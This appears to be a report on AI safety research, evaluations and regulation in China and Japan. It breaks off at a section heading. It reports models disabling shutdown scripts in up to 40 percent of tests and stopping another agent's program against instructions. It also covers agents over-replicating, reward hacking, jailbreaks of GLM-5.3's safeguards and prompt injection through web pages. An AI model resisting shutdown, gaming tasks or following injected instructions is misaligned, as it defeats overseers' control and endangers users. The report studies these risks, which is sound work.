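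The Fudan team mostly measured whether a system can replicate when told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents make too many copies of themselves without being told to. They gave agents realistic jobs, such as keeping an online service running as demand rose and fell, and let them start extra copies of themselves to share the load. In some scenarios, the agents also faced the threat of termination. If the load required four copies and an agent started seven, the three extra copies counted as overuse. In late 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* highlighted recent Chinese papers on several subjects, including measuring the risk of such uninstructed replication.

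The team combined how often this happened and how severe it was into a risk score. More than half of the 21 models scored above 0.5, the researchers' chosen safety threshold. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent may start too many copies out of poor judgment about demand rather than a drive to survive. But the consequences for the operator could be the same either way.

A third paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment*, is about why alignment training is fragile. It is by Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University, and it won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The team trained models to give safe answers, then trained them on unsafe ones. Models given more safe training lost their good behavior faster at first. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those trained on more text before alignment.

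Their explanation is that a model learns from far more text in its initial training than in alignment, so the alignment data influences it much less. They compare this to a spring, which pulls back harder the further it is stretched. If they are right, developers can't make a model reliably safe just by adding more examples of good behavior, and anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can cheaply undo its safeguards. The experiments used fairly small models, so the strength of the effect in the best current systems is uncertain.

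### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory has also written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous. It published them with Concordia in July 2025 as the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with test results for existing models. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the tests build on the best practices used elsewhere.

The framework has two thresholds for each type of risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable level of risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

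A model's position depends on what it can do, where it is deployed and who might cause the harm. For example, a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is more dangerous as a public chatbot than on an isolated computer in a chemistry department.

The laboratory tested recent models from several countries for seven kinds of risk and found that none crossed a red line. No model reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical weapons. For deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

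The finding on self-replication looks reassuring compared with the Fudan paper, which appeared four months earlier, and *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, which came from the same laboratory two months later. The difference shows how much the results depend on the task and threshold the researchers choose. These results are also more than a year old. The models of late 2026 are much better at hacking and AI research, so they might not still be below the yellow lines.

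The framework doesn't bind anyone outside the laboratory. It may still influence the official rules, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, China's main standards body in this area. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting on March 31. The vice-chairs include people from the national computer emergency response center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, who are likely to have other priorities as well.

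### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries. Unlike Britain's institute, it is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no large testing staff of its own.

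Some of the association's members were already doing the work of an AI safety institute. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, from October 2024, lists Shanghai AI Laboratory as a candidate because of its safety benchmarks and its widely used testing platform, OpenCompass, even though safety was not the laboratory's stated purpose. The association's main contribution is to give foreign governments and institutes a point of contact.

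In a 2025 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment said that the government's support, too, probably stems mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions, and that China's leaders put economic growth through AI first. It suggested the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of how seriously the leadership took frontier safety.

The results of that test were mixed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, where the association's safety session included a warning about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Companies also renewed safety commitments under the association's name. But AI Frontiers found that the new version put only slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, and that DeepSeek was missing from it.

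Other state-linked bodies have been lukewarm about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that the risk is real but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, so its researchers evidently take frontier risks seriously when the harm seems close.

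### Why independent groups are rare

In the United States and Britain, much early safety research took place at small nonprofits that relied on donations. China has few such groups. Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the survey of students in Beijing and is now a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, examined the reasons in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026. According to EconoTimes, Corvino argues that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few established full-time jobs.

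Donors in China gave 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) to social organizations and Red Cross bodies in 2023, and 14.6 billion of that went to scientific research. At a cost of 400,000 yuan per researcher, a thousandth of the research money would pay for 36 people. But nobody has published how much of it, if any, reaches AI safety. Companies gave 77 percent of all donations and individuals only 22 percent, whereas the early American safety groups depended on a few rich individuals who were unusually interested in the subject. Large-scale charity is also fairly new in China. Corvino dates its expansion to the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and the country's first general charity law to 2016.

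The Overseas NGO Law makes it hard for foreign donors to fill the gap. Suppose a foundation in California wants to pay three researchers in Hangzhou to study deception in AI models for a year. To do this legally, it must either register an office in China or find a Chinese partner to file the project as a temporary activity. The partner must be an established body, such as a university or a registered social organization, and the money must pass through the partner's bank account. The researchers would find it much easier to join a university, and Concordia would then count their papers as university research.

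Politics adds another constraint. Since 2023, China's charity law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A Chinese group that campaigned against its government's AI policy, as some American groups do, would be taking a serious risk. According to an article on Lawfare, courts, companies, journalists and civil society all press the US government on AI, while in China experts can advise and citizens can complain online, but neither is an independent source of pressure.

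Jacques Thibodeau, who writes on LessWrong as jacquesthibs, reaches the same conclusion in "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China", an earlier essay that Thibodeau cites in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). If that playbook means founding a nonprofit, raising money from donors, publishing warnings and lobbying politicians, each step is harder in China for the reasons above. Thibodeau adds that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect artificial general intelligence, roughly as capable as people, but not superintelligence far beyond it. A company with those expectations has more reason to worry about misuse than about losing control.

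An approach that works within Chinese institutions might do better. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that China's leaders came to regard climate change as their own problem in the late 2000s, and that they will need to see AI safety the same way, as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. Research from Fudan or Shanghai AI Laboratory could help more with this than translated warnings from California, since officials already rely on these institutions for advice.

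Selling safety services to companies is another possibility. CMLKevin and Sun plan to check the training tasks that Chinese developers buy from outside suppliers. Many of these tasks have flaws that allow reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without solving the problem. In two-thirds of the tasks in one set released by the electronics company Xiaomi, a model could look for the answer in the record of past changes to the code, where it had leaked. A model that learns to cheat on such tasks may also cheat elsewhere. According to CMLKevin and Sun, the companies know about the problem but assign few people to it, because project leaders want their senior researchers to work on capabilities. Such a business can work only on dangers that companies will pay to reduce, so it is poorly suited to research on more distant risks.

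There are small signs of change. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes attending the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026.

### Content safety and imitation

Critics could object that much of this research is really about content safety, and Chinese regulation gives them good reason to suspect it. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the group Human Rights in China, cites a study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the country's technical standards for generative AI. Concordia AI itself noted in 2024 that the safety committees of Chinese industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security.

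Some of the papers Concordia counts do concern the content that models produce. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models on ordinary harmlessness and also on Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia also counts papers on watermarks and deepfakes, although they have little to do with catastrophic risk. But research on power-seeking does not help a model pass a censor's test. Tianjin University's OpenEval checks models for power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems, and another Shanghai benchmark, SALAD-Bench, has more than 200 questions on dangers such as biological weapons, malware and attacks on infrastructure. The three papers described above have nothing to do with political content either.

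No one has published an estimate of how many of the papers a skeptic would reject. If half of those from April 2026 were about content, about 28 would remain, which is nearly twice the full monthly total for early 2024. The objection therefore lowers the estimate of the field's size considerably, but it doesn't show that the whole field is a branch of censorship.

Lao Mein, a LessWrong user living in China, made the charge of imitation earlier, in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023). Lao Mein wrote that Chinese safety forums consisted mostly of expatriates and people living abroad, who repeated or translated Western ideas. Lao Mein knew of only one group in the country doing technical alignment research, and its founder was paying for everything personally.

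This may have fairly described the circle around LessWrong and effective altruism, but it left out Chinese university researchers, many of whom had probably never visited the forums. By Concordia's count, they were already producing about six frontier safety papers a month.

Chinese researchers take many of their questions from Western work. Microsoft Research Asia, for example, set out to improve Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds resemble ones that Western companies published earlier. But borrowing questions is normal in science, and the answers can still be new. The Fudan team tested for a danger that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested for, and reached a different conclusion.

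Lao Mein also reported that coworkers usually found AI risk interesting, said they might change jobs if a company working on it paid well, and went back to their tasks. The sequel, *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), therefore proposed building the field by overpaying good researchers and letting them tell their friends. It also advised avoiding effective altruism because Lao Mein thought its emphasis on altruism would put off most Chinese people. If the coworkers were typical, the shortage of safety researchers in China has more to do with salaries than with disbelief in the risks.

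## China: what AI developers test and publish

Chinese AI developers have published safety test results for very few of their released models. Regulators make them run many tests before a public launch, but most are about content. In the second half of 2026, some companies began to do more: DeepSeek paid an outside group to test a model, Z.ai held back a release for extra checks, and ByteDance set up an alignment department.

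### Published results for 857 models

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models. Nine models, or 1.1 percent of the total, had a result by the day of launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had some safety statement but no test result for that specific model.

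The percentage is so low partly because SemiAnalysis counted every release, an average of 95 models per company, or about 17 a year. No company trains that many new flagship models. Developers usually release a model in several sizes, then add minor updates and versions specialized for uses such as coding or images. A company that publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest model in a family of eight scores one out of eight, although the seven smaller models are probably less dangerous. The review also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such tests.

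Counting only flagship models would give a higher rate. If 100 of the 857 models were flagships and all 31 published results were for them, the best case for the companies, the rate would still be only 31 percent.

Of the 31 models with a result, 22 got it only after launch, and minor releases with no result don't affect that proportion. Late results are of limited use for open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the developer can't recall the copies.

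Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. They must have run some, since Chinese law requires content tests for public chatbots. But if a company publishes nothing about whether its model will help with a cyberattack, a customer in Brazil can't tell whether the company tested for this.

### How American developers compare

There is no American figure to compare with the 3.6 percent. A count of every model Google and Meta have released since 2021, including small and experimental ones, would probably also produce a low percentage.

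The leading American companies publish more about their flagship models than Chinese developers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally release a safety report with each one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades American, Chinese and European developers, credits Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models scheme or can do AI research on their own, and OpenAI with strong external testing.

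The index also criticizes American companies. It recommends that Anthropic restore an earlier commitment to pause under certain conditions, which the company weakened in the third version of its safety policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and its graders share significant concerns about advanced AI. The graders are probably stricter than most experts would be, though this applies to companies from every country.

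American developers are less open about products built on their models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of 30 leading AI agents, mostly from the United States and China. Only four had their own system card, a document that sets out a system's tests and risks. Poor disclosure is therefore common in the industry, and the two countries differ most clearly in what their top few laboratories publish about their best models.

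### The evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned

In November 2026 Concordia AI, the Beijing group that counts China's safety papers, published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a detailed evaluation that is unusual because DeepSeek paid for it. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings. The fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. These terms remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has some reason to be lenient.

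Concordia tested the model for cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its predecessor from April and with three rivals: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the tests with and without guardrails, which are extra protections around a model. It used only the interface DeepSeek offers to outside programmers and had no access to the model's internals.

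In all five areas, the model was less capable of causing harm than the best closed and open-weight models. It could help someone find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, so it could make certain risky laboratory work easier to learn. Its attempts to manipulate people were easier to detect than its predecessor's. It also refused to persuade people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the other models.

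When testers adapted their attacks to the defenses of DeepSeek's model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, and with them the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. But anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without guardrails, so the scores without them are the relevant ones for a determined attacker.

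In tests for loss of control, the model showed little ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long. But to avoid being switched off, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

A second Chinese group got a similar figure without DeepSeek's funding. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Beijing organization whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, through the public interface. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. With explicit instructions to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent. In a separate test, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that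 program alone.

The two figures are so close partly by luck, since the models and tests were different. Still, the paid evaluation doesn't look any more lenient than the unpaid one. The drop to 2 percent suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task rather than to survive, and Fangcun's researchers interpret it similarly. That is more reassuring than a survival drive, but it means that safety can depend on whether an operator includes one sentence.

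Both groups also warn that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested. This could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave better because it infers that someone is watching, or disable a shutdown script because it treats the situation as a game.

Concordia published the evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 on November 26, more than three months after the date in the model's name. By then, DeepSeek had already released V4.1 Flash. Under SemiAnalysis's rules, V4 Pro 0813 would now count as having a published result, but not as having had one at launch.

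### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia also tests models on its own initiative. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform uses benchmarks and simulated attacks to track how much frontier models could contribute to misuse or loss of control.

The trend in 2026 was mostly bad. In May, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

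Some of the August increase may be due to a change of method, because Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July. But risk can also rise while safeguards improve. A model that refuses twice as many dangerous requests as its predecessor may still be more dangerous if it gives far more useful help with the rest. The platform covers frontier models in general, so its results don't show that Chinese models are getting worse compared with American ones.

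### GLM-5.3 and ByteDance's new department

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, announced its model GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but held back the parameters. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned, and that Z.ai wanted to strengthen its protections first. Z.ai released the parameters on August 28, later than it had first promised. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that the company added two weeks of safety evaluation before the release.

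*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a governance researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. According to GLM-5.3's documentation, the model's hacking skills emerged faster than expected, and its score on one test of exploiting vulnerabilities was 54.4, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

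The protections seem to have been weak. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring can work on Z.ai's own servers, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. The license requires a safety review only from organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so the requirement wouldn't apply to a small criminal group.

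Four weeks after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look reckless. A US government testing center had also rated the model's hacking abilities very highly, which supports Anthropic's claim about what the model can do but doesn't settle how weak the safeguards are.

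Z.ai recognized a risk, tested for it, told the public and postponed the release, which is more than Chinese developers had done before. But if Anthropic's figures are roughly right, two weeks were not enough to fix the problem.

On October 13, *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (Yicai Global) described an internal email about a new department at Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit. The department's tasks include alignment training, safety tests, risk monitoring and preventing misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Chinese newspaper The Paper called it the first department of its kind at a frontier laboratory in China.

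According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), Seed wants to recruit ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promises them computing power comparable to its frontier-model teams' and says it will seek independent testing. If CMLKevin and Sun's estimate of five to ten safety staff per company is right for ByteDance, the hiring would at least double the number, though ten people seems very few for such a large company. The promise of computing power may matter more, since safety researchers can't test or retrain large models without it.

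ByteDance has another department with "safety" in its name. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) reported in August that the top-level unit grew out of a global data team. A count of safety departments by name would include both, although this one's listed work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data, which has little to do with loss of control.

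In October, AI Safety in China covered smaller changes at two other companies: Moonshot's efforts to curb cyber offense by its Kimi models and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents.

### What the content rules require

Chinese companies must satisfy the regulator on content before they can do business at home. Under rules from 2023, any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical standard from the TC260 committee explains how to do the assessment.

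The 2024 version of the standard, which CSET translated, requires the company's staff to draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two other sets of questions test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. Without the second limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics or history at all.

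The same document asked developers, in a single passage, to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it gave no test or pass mark for any of these. When the first national AI security standards came out in 2025, AI Safety in China noted that they also focused on current harms rather than frontier risks.

A manager with a fixed budget will therefore pay for the content tests first, since a company faces no comparable penalty for never checking whether its model resists shutdown. Publishing the results of such a check can even hurt the company, because journalists and competitors will quote the worst number.

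The content category does include some nonpolitical dangers. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide to responding to AI incidents, with content as the first of three incident types. Concordia AI noted that one of the guide's examples of a content incident is an AI system that shares hacking techniques. A company that follows the guide would have to deal with some misuse, even though the guide doesn't explicitly mention frontier risks.

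China's regulator could also add tests for hacking or biology to the checkpoint that new chatbots must already pass, without building a new system. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes its title from Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic restricted because of its hacking skills. However, the 2023 rules cover services for the public in China, so they would not stop someone in another country from downloading and running a Chinese open-weight model.

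Courts may give companies another reason to test. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court on generative AI software. Under the opinion, a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company that had tested its agent properly could use the records in its defense. But a record of a known flaw that the company never fixed would help the plaintiff, which could make companies more reluctant to publish test results.

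European law may also have influenced DeepSeek's evaluation. The evaluation is called a "systemic risk assessment", a term from the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, and its five test areas closely match the main risks in the EU's code of practice. Concordia was one of 20 organizations that the European AI Office chose for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. A report in this format would be useful to a company with European customers, though DeepSeek may simply have wanted to know how safe its model was.

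### TC260 on loss of control

Chinese officials recognize loss of control as a risk. Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, made preventing it a guiding principle. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Less than two weeks before it covered the new framework, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

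A framework has little direct effect on companies, because it lists risks and leaves the tests to later standards. TC260 has been slow to write these standards. In January 2025 it published a plan for standards to implement the first framework, but by the spring of 2026 it had not updated the plan to match version 2.0, according to Concordia AI.

Its priorities for 2026, published in April, mostly covered nearer-term problems: classifying AI applications by risk, judging how mature a company's security is, protecting personal data, and regulating chatbots that imitate people. The list also included agent safety and guardrails, the items closest to loss of control. The rule on refusing forbidden questions works because a standard sets a number that a regulator can check. Loss of control would get similar attention if a standard limited how often a model may disable a shutdown script.

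Officials can move faster when a problem has already appeared. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became very popular in China. The industry ministry warned about security holes in February, and in March the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it safely. The Ministry of State Security published its own advice as a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a phrase that got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. These warnings were mostly about security, but the emergency team also mentioned that the agent could misread its user's wishes, which is a small failure of alignment.

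### How CAICT tests models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, does much of China's government-backed testing. It works with the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body, to recruit companies. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two models from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT's tests have identified serious risks, but that CAICT withholds the models' names in most of its results.

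Hiding the names probably makes companies more willing to participate. But it also prevents anyone from matching a result to a model, so some of SemiAnalysis's 813 models without disclosure may have gone through CAICT's tests. Customers can't use the results to avoid the worst models, and a company with bad results has less reason to fix its models.

In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. The new one adds agents, industries such as energy and finance, and a "frontier safety" category that includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI calls version 2.0 the benchmark's most comprehensive revision so far.

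The first results from 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this pattern if developers had spent years preparing for content tests. An agent that refuses to write an insult can still follow instructions on a web page to delete a user's files.

CAICT has been slower with the frontier category. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results. During 2025, its published results had narrowed to two subjects, hallucinations and the security of coding models.

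CAICT's apparent ranking of the risks may help explain why the test for loss of control came after others. CAICT is apparently the think tank mentioned earlier that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in late 2025, though the benchmark still included that risk a few months later. It published a long report on AI safety and security governance in 2025, which ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates in part.

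China has no state body that regularly tests frontier models and names the models in the results it publishes. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that the China AI Safety and Development Association did not appear to be set up for independent testing. So small private groups such as Concordia and Fangcun do much of this work.

### What companies have promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their plans before the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline. Published thresholds would help outsiders judge cases such as GLM-5.3,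 where Zhipu found that a dangerous ability had grown faster than expected and had to decide how much extra testing was enough.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge issued by the AI Industry Alliance, CAICT's partner in testing. The pledge covered much more of the domestic industry than the Seoul commitments did. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data, be more transparent and do research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the pledge did not require them to say in advance when they would stop developing or deploying a model.

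In early February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on agent safety, again through the alliance. Concordia AI notes that the alliance was working on agents before OpenClaw made them a national concern, so these commitments were not just a reaction to the news.

All of these promises are voluntary, but outsiders can check the one about transparency. SemiAnalysis's total starts in 2021, so most of it may reveal little about what companies did after they signed. A better test would count how many of the flagship models released since December 2024 had a safety result on the day of launch. Even if all nine results that SemiAnalysis found to be published by launch came from that period, they would average one per company in 21 months.

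## Japan: building an alignment research community

Japan has roughly ten small AI safety organizations besides its government institute. Volunteers run most of them, and many of the people involved come from abroad. Far more Japanese researchers work on making AI products reliable, but few of them have joined the alignment community.

### The first meetings and the 2023 conference

According to Esa Koskinen's 2026 essay *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, AI safety gatherings in Japan began in 2018. Koskinen is the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, which started in January 2023 and made the meetings regular. It mainly held study groups, a common format in Japan.

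The first Japan AI Alignment Conference followed in March 2023. Conjecture, an alignment startup in London, organized it with Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, covered the costs and some of the travel. The organizers had planned for 30 to 40 people but got 65 and had to turn others away. Of the 65, 27 were from Japan, 21 were from Western countries and 17 joined online.

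In a survey after the event, 91 percent of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned something about alignment, and most respondents left feeling that the problem was urgent. Western participants got less out of it, and one found it no help. The attendees had chosen to spend a weekend on the subject, so they were easier to persuade than most people, but their answers suggest that the basic argument can convince Japanese researchers.

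The organizers also wrote about what had gone wrong. Only after sending the invitations did they learn that RIKEN, one of Japan's largest research institutes, was holding an event the same weekend. They bought audio-visual equipment at the last minute when they should have used the venue's. Their biggest difficulty was explaining alignment. Some participants struggled with the English, and some with what the organizers called differences in "ontology", the basic categories people use to think about a subject. The organizers suggested that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto lead many Japanese people to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and well-meaning by default. People who expect this need an argument for why an AI's goals might be dangerous, but the talks had mostly taken the danger for granted. For future events, the organizers planned to use less technical language and give small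 groups more concrete research proposals.

The conference had some lasting effects. Participants set up an online chat group that soon had nearly 150 members, and some began translating alignment texts into Japanese. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time.

### A Tokyo conference with few Japanese speakers

In April 2024, AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, a small AI laboratory in Tokyo, held a conference called Technical AI Safety. It had 18 talks, including some by researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 105 people attended in person. Most attendees lived in Japan, but most were not Japanese nationals, and only about 20 percent were native speakers of Japanese.

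The talks were in English because simultaneous translation cost too much. The organizers had translated the website and press releases and had written to many Japanese universities, so a lack of publicity probably doesn't explain the low Japanese attendance. They suggested that Japanese speakers who expected to struggle with the English had stayed away, or that migrants were more interested in AI safety than Japanese nationals. Attendance figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

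The conference returned in 2025 as an afternoon workshop, and its event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025), lists 169 attendees. It moved to Oxford in May 2026. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026) lists an Oxford research group as a partner and MATS, a training program for safety researchers, as the sponsor. Koskinen considers the move a loss because Tokyo had created a successful event but had no funded organizations to keep it there.

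### ALIGN

The AI Alignment Network, or ALIGN, is a nonprofit that works much more in Japanese. Ryota Kanai, the chief executive of Araya, co-founded it, and its chair is Koichi Takahashi, who works on AI for science at RIKEN and Keio University. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) reported about 100 active members in ALIGN's online workspace, most of them volunteers. Takahashi also said that Japan had paid little attention to the long-term risks of AI and that few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. Over the next 18 months, ALIGN aimed to make the subject a normal part of research and public debate in Japan. It ran webinars and study groups, and in July 2024 it planned to launch what it called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese.

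Takahashi distinguishes between narrow and broad alignment. Narrow alignment means aligning today's AI in the usual sense and preventing its misuse. Broad alignment also covers controlling more capable future systems and how a society of people and AI systems can live in harmony. Suppose every household had an assistant that faithfully served its owner, and the assistants outbid one another for scarce medical appointments. Each would be aligned in the narrow sense, but the society would still have a problem.

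ALIGN's members have brought this interest in groups of agents to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), whose annual conference is held mainly in Japanese. In May 2025, Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN and the University of Tokyo helped organize a session of five papers, most with authors from Japanese universities. In June 2026, Yusuke Hayashi, a director of ALIGN, helped organize a session that included models of how social norms form and how AI agents learn from one another. Another paper there analyzed what the society's journal had published about AI safety. A neighboring session, *AI and Society* (2026), included a paper on whether near-perfect communication between superintelligences could be a basis for ethics.

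These sessions show that Japanese academics will discuss such questions in Japanese at an ordinary conference, but the sessions are a small part of the program. The one Hayashi helped organize was number 49 in the list of specially organized sessions.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

The government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, and the institute's staff work inside a government agency for information technology. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The definition covers physical, psychological and economic harm but doesn't mention loss of control.

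The institute mostly produces guides for businesses, on subjects such as evaluating AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, managing data and appointing a chief AI officer. It has also taken part in joint tests of models in several languages, and it co-organized a session on the safety of large models at the 2025 JSAI conference. Its staff publish some research. For example, *Automated Crosswalk Toward Greater Interoperability in AI Safety*, by Semitsu, Kiribuchi and colleagues, deals with automatically comparing the many AI safety documents that countries and organizations have written.

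The government itself is dissatisfied with the institute. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), admitted that the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or test models itself. J-AISI had released a free testing tool in 2025, but according to the plan, NEC and other contractors built it. J-AISI also didn't check models for hidden backdoors or attempts to manipulate users' opinions.

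At the time, J-AISI had 31 staff, some of them shared with other bodies. The plan is to have 60 within about a year and 100 within about three, and the prime minister has asked for 200, to match Britain. The institute received 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, 23 times as much as the year before. Part of the money will fund preparations for testing whether frontier models could help with serious misuse, including producing chemical and biological weapons. Hiring may be harder than getting the money, because civil service rules limit what J-AISI can pay.

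### Which programs can spot an unsafe answer in Japanese?

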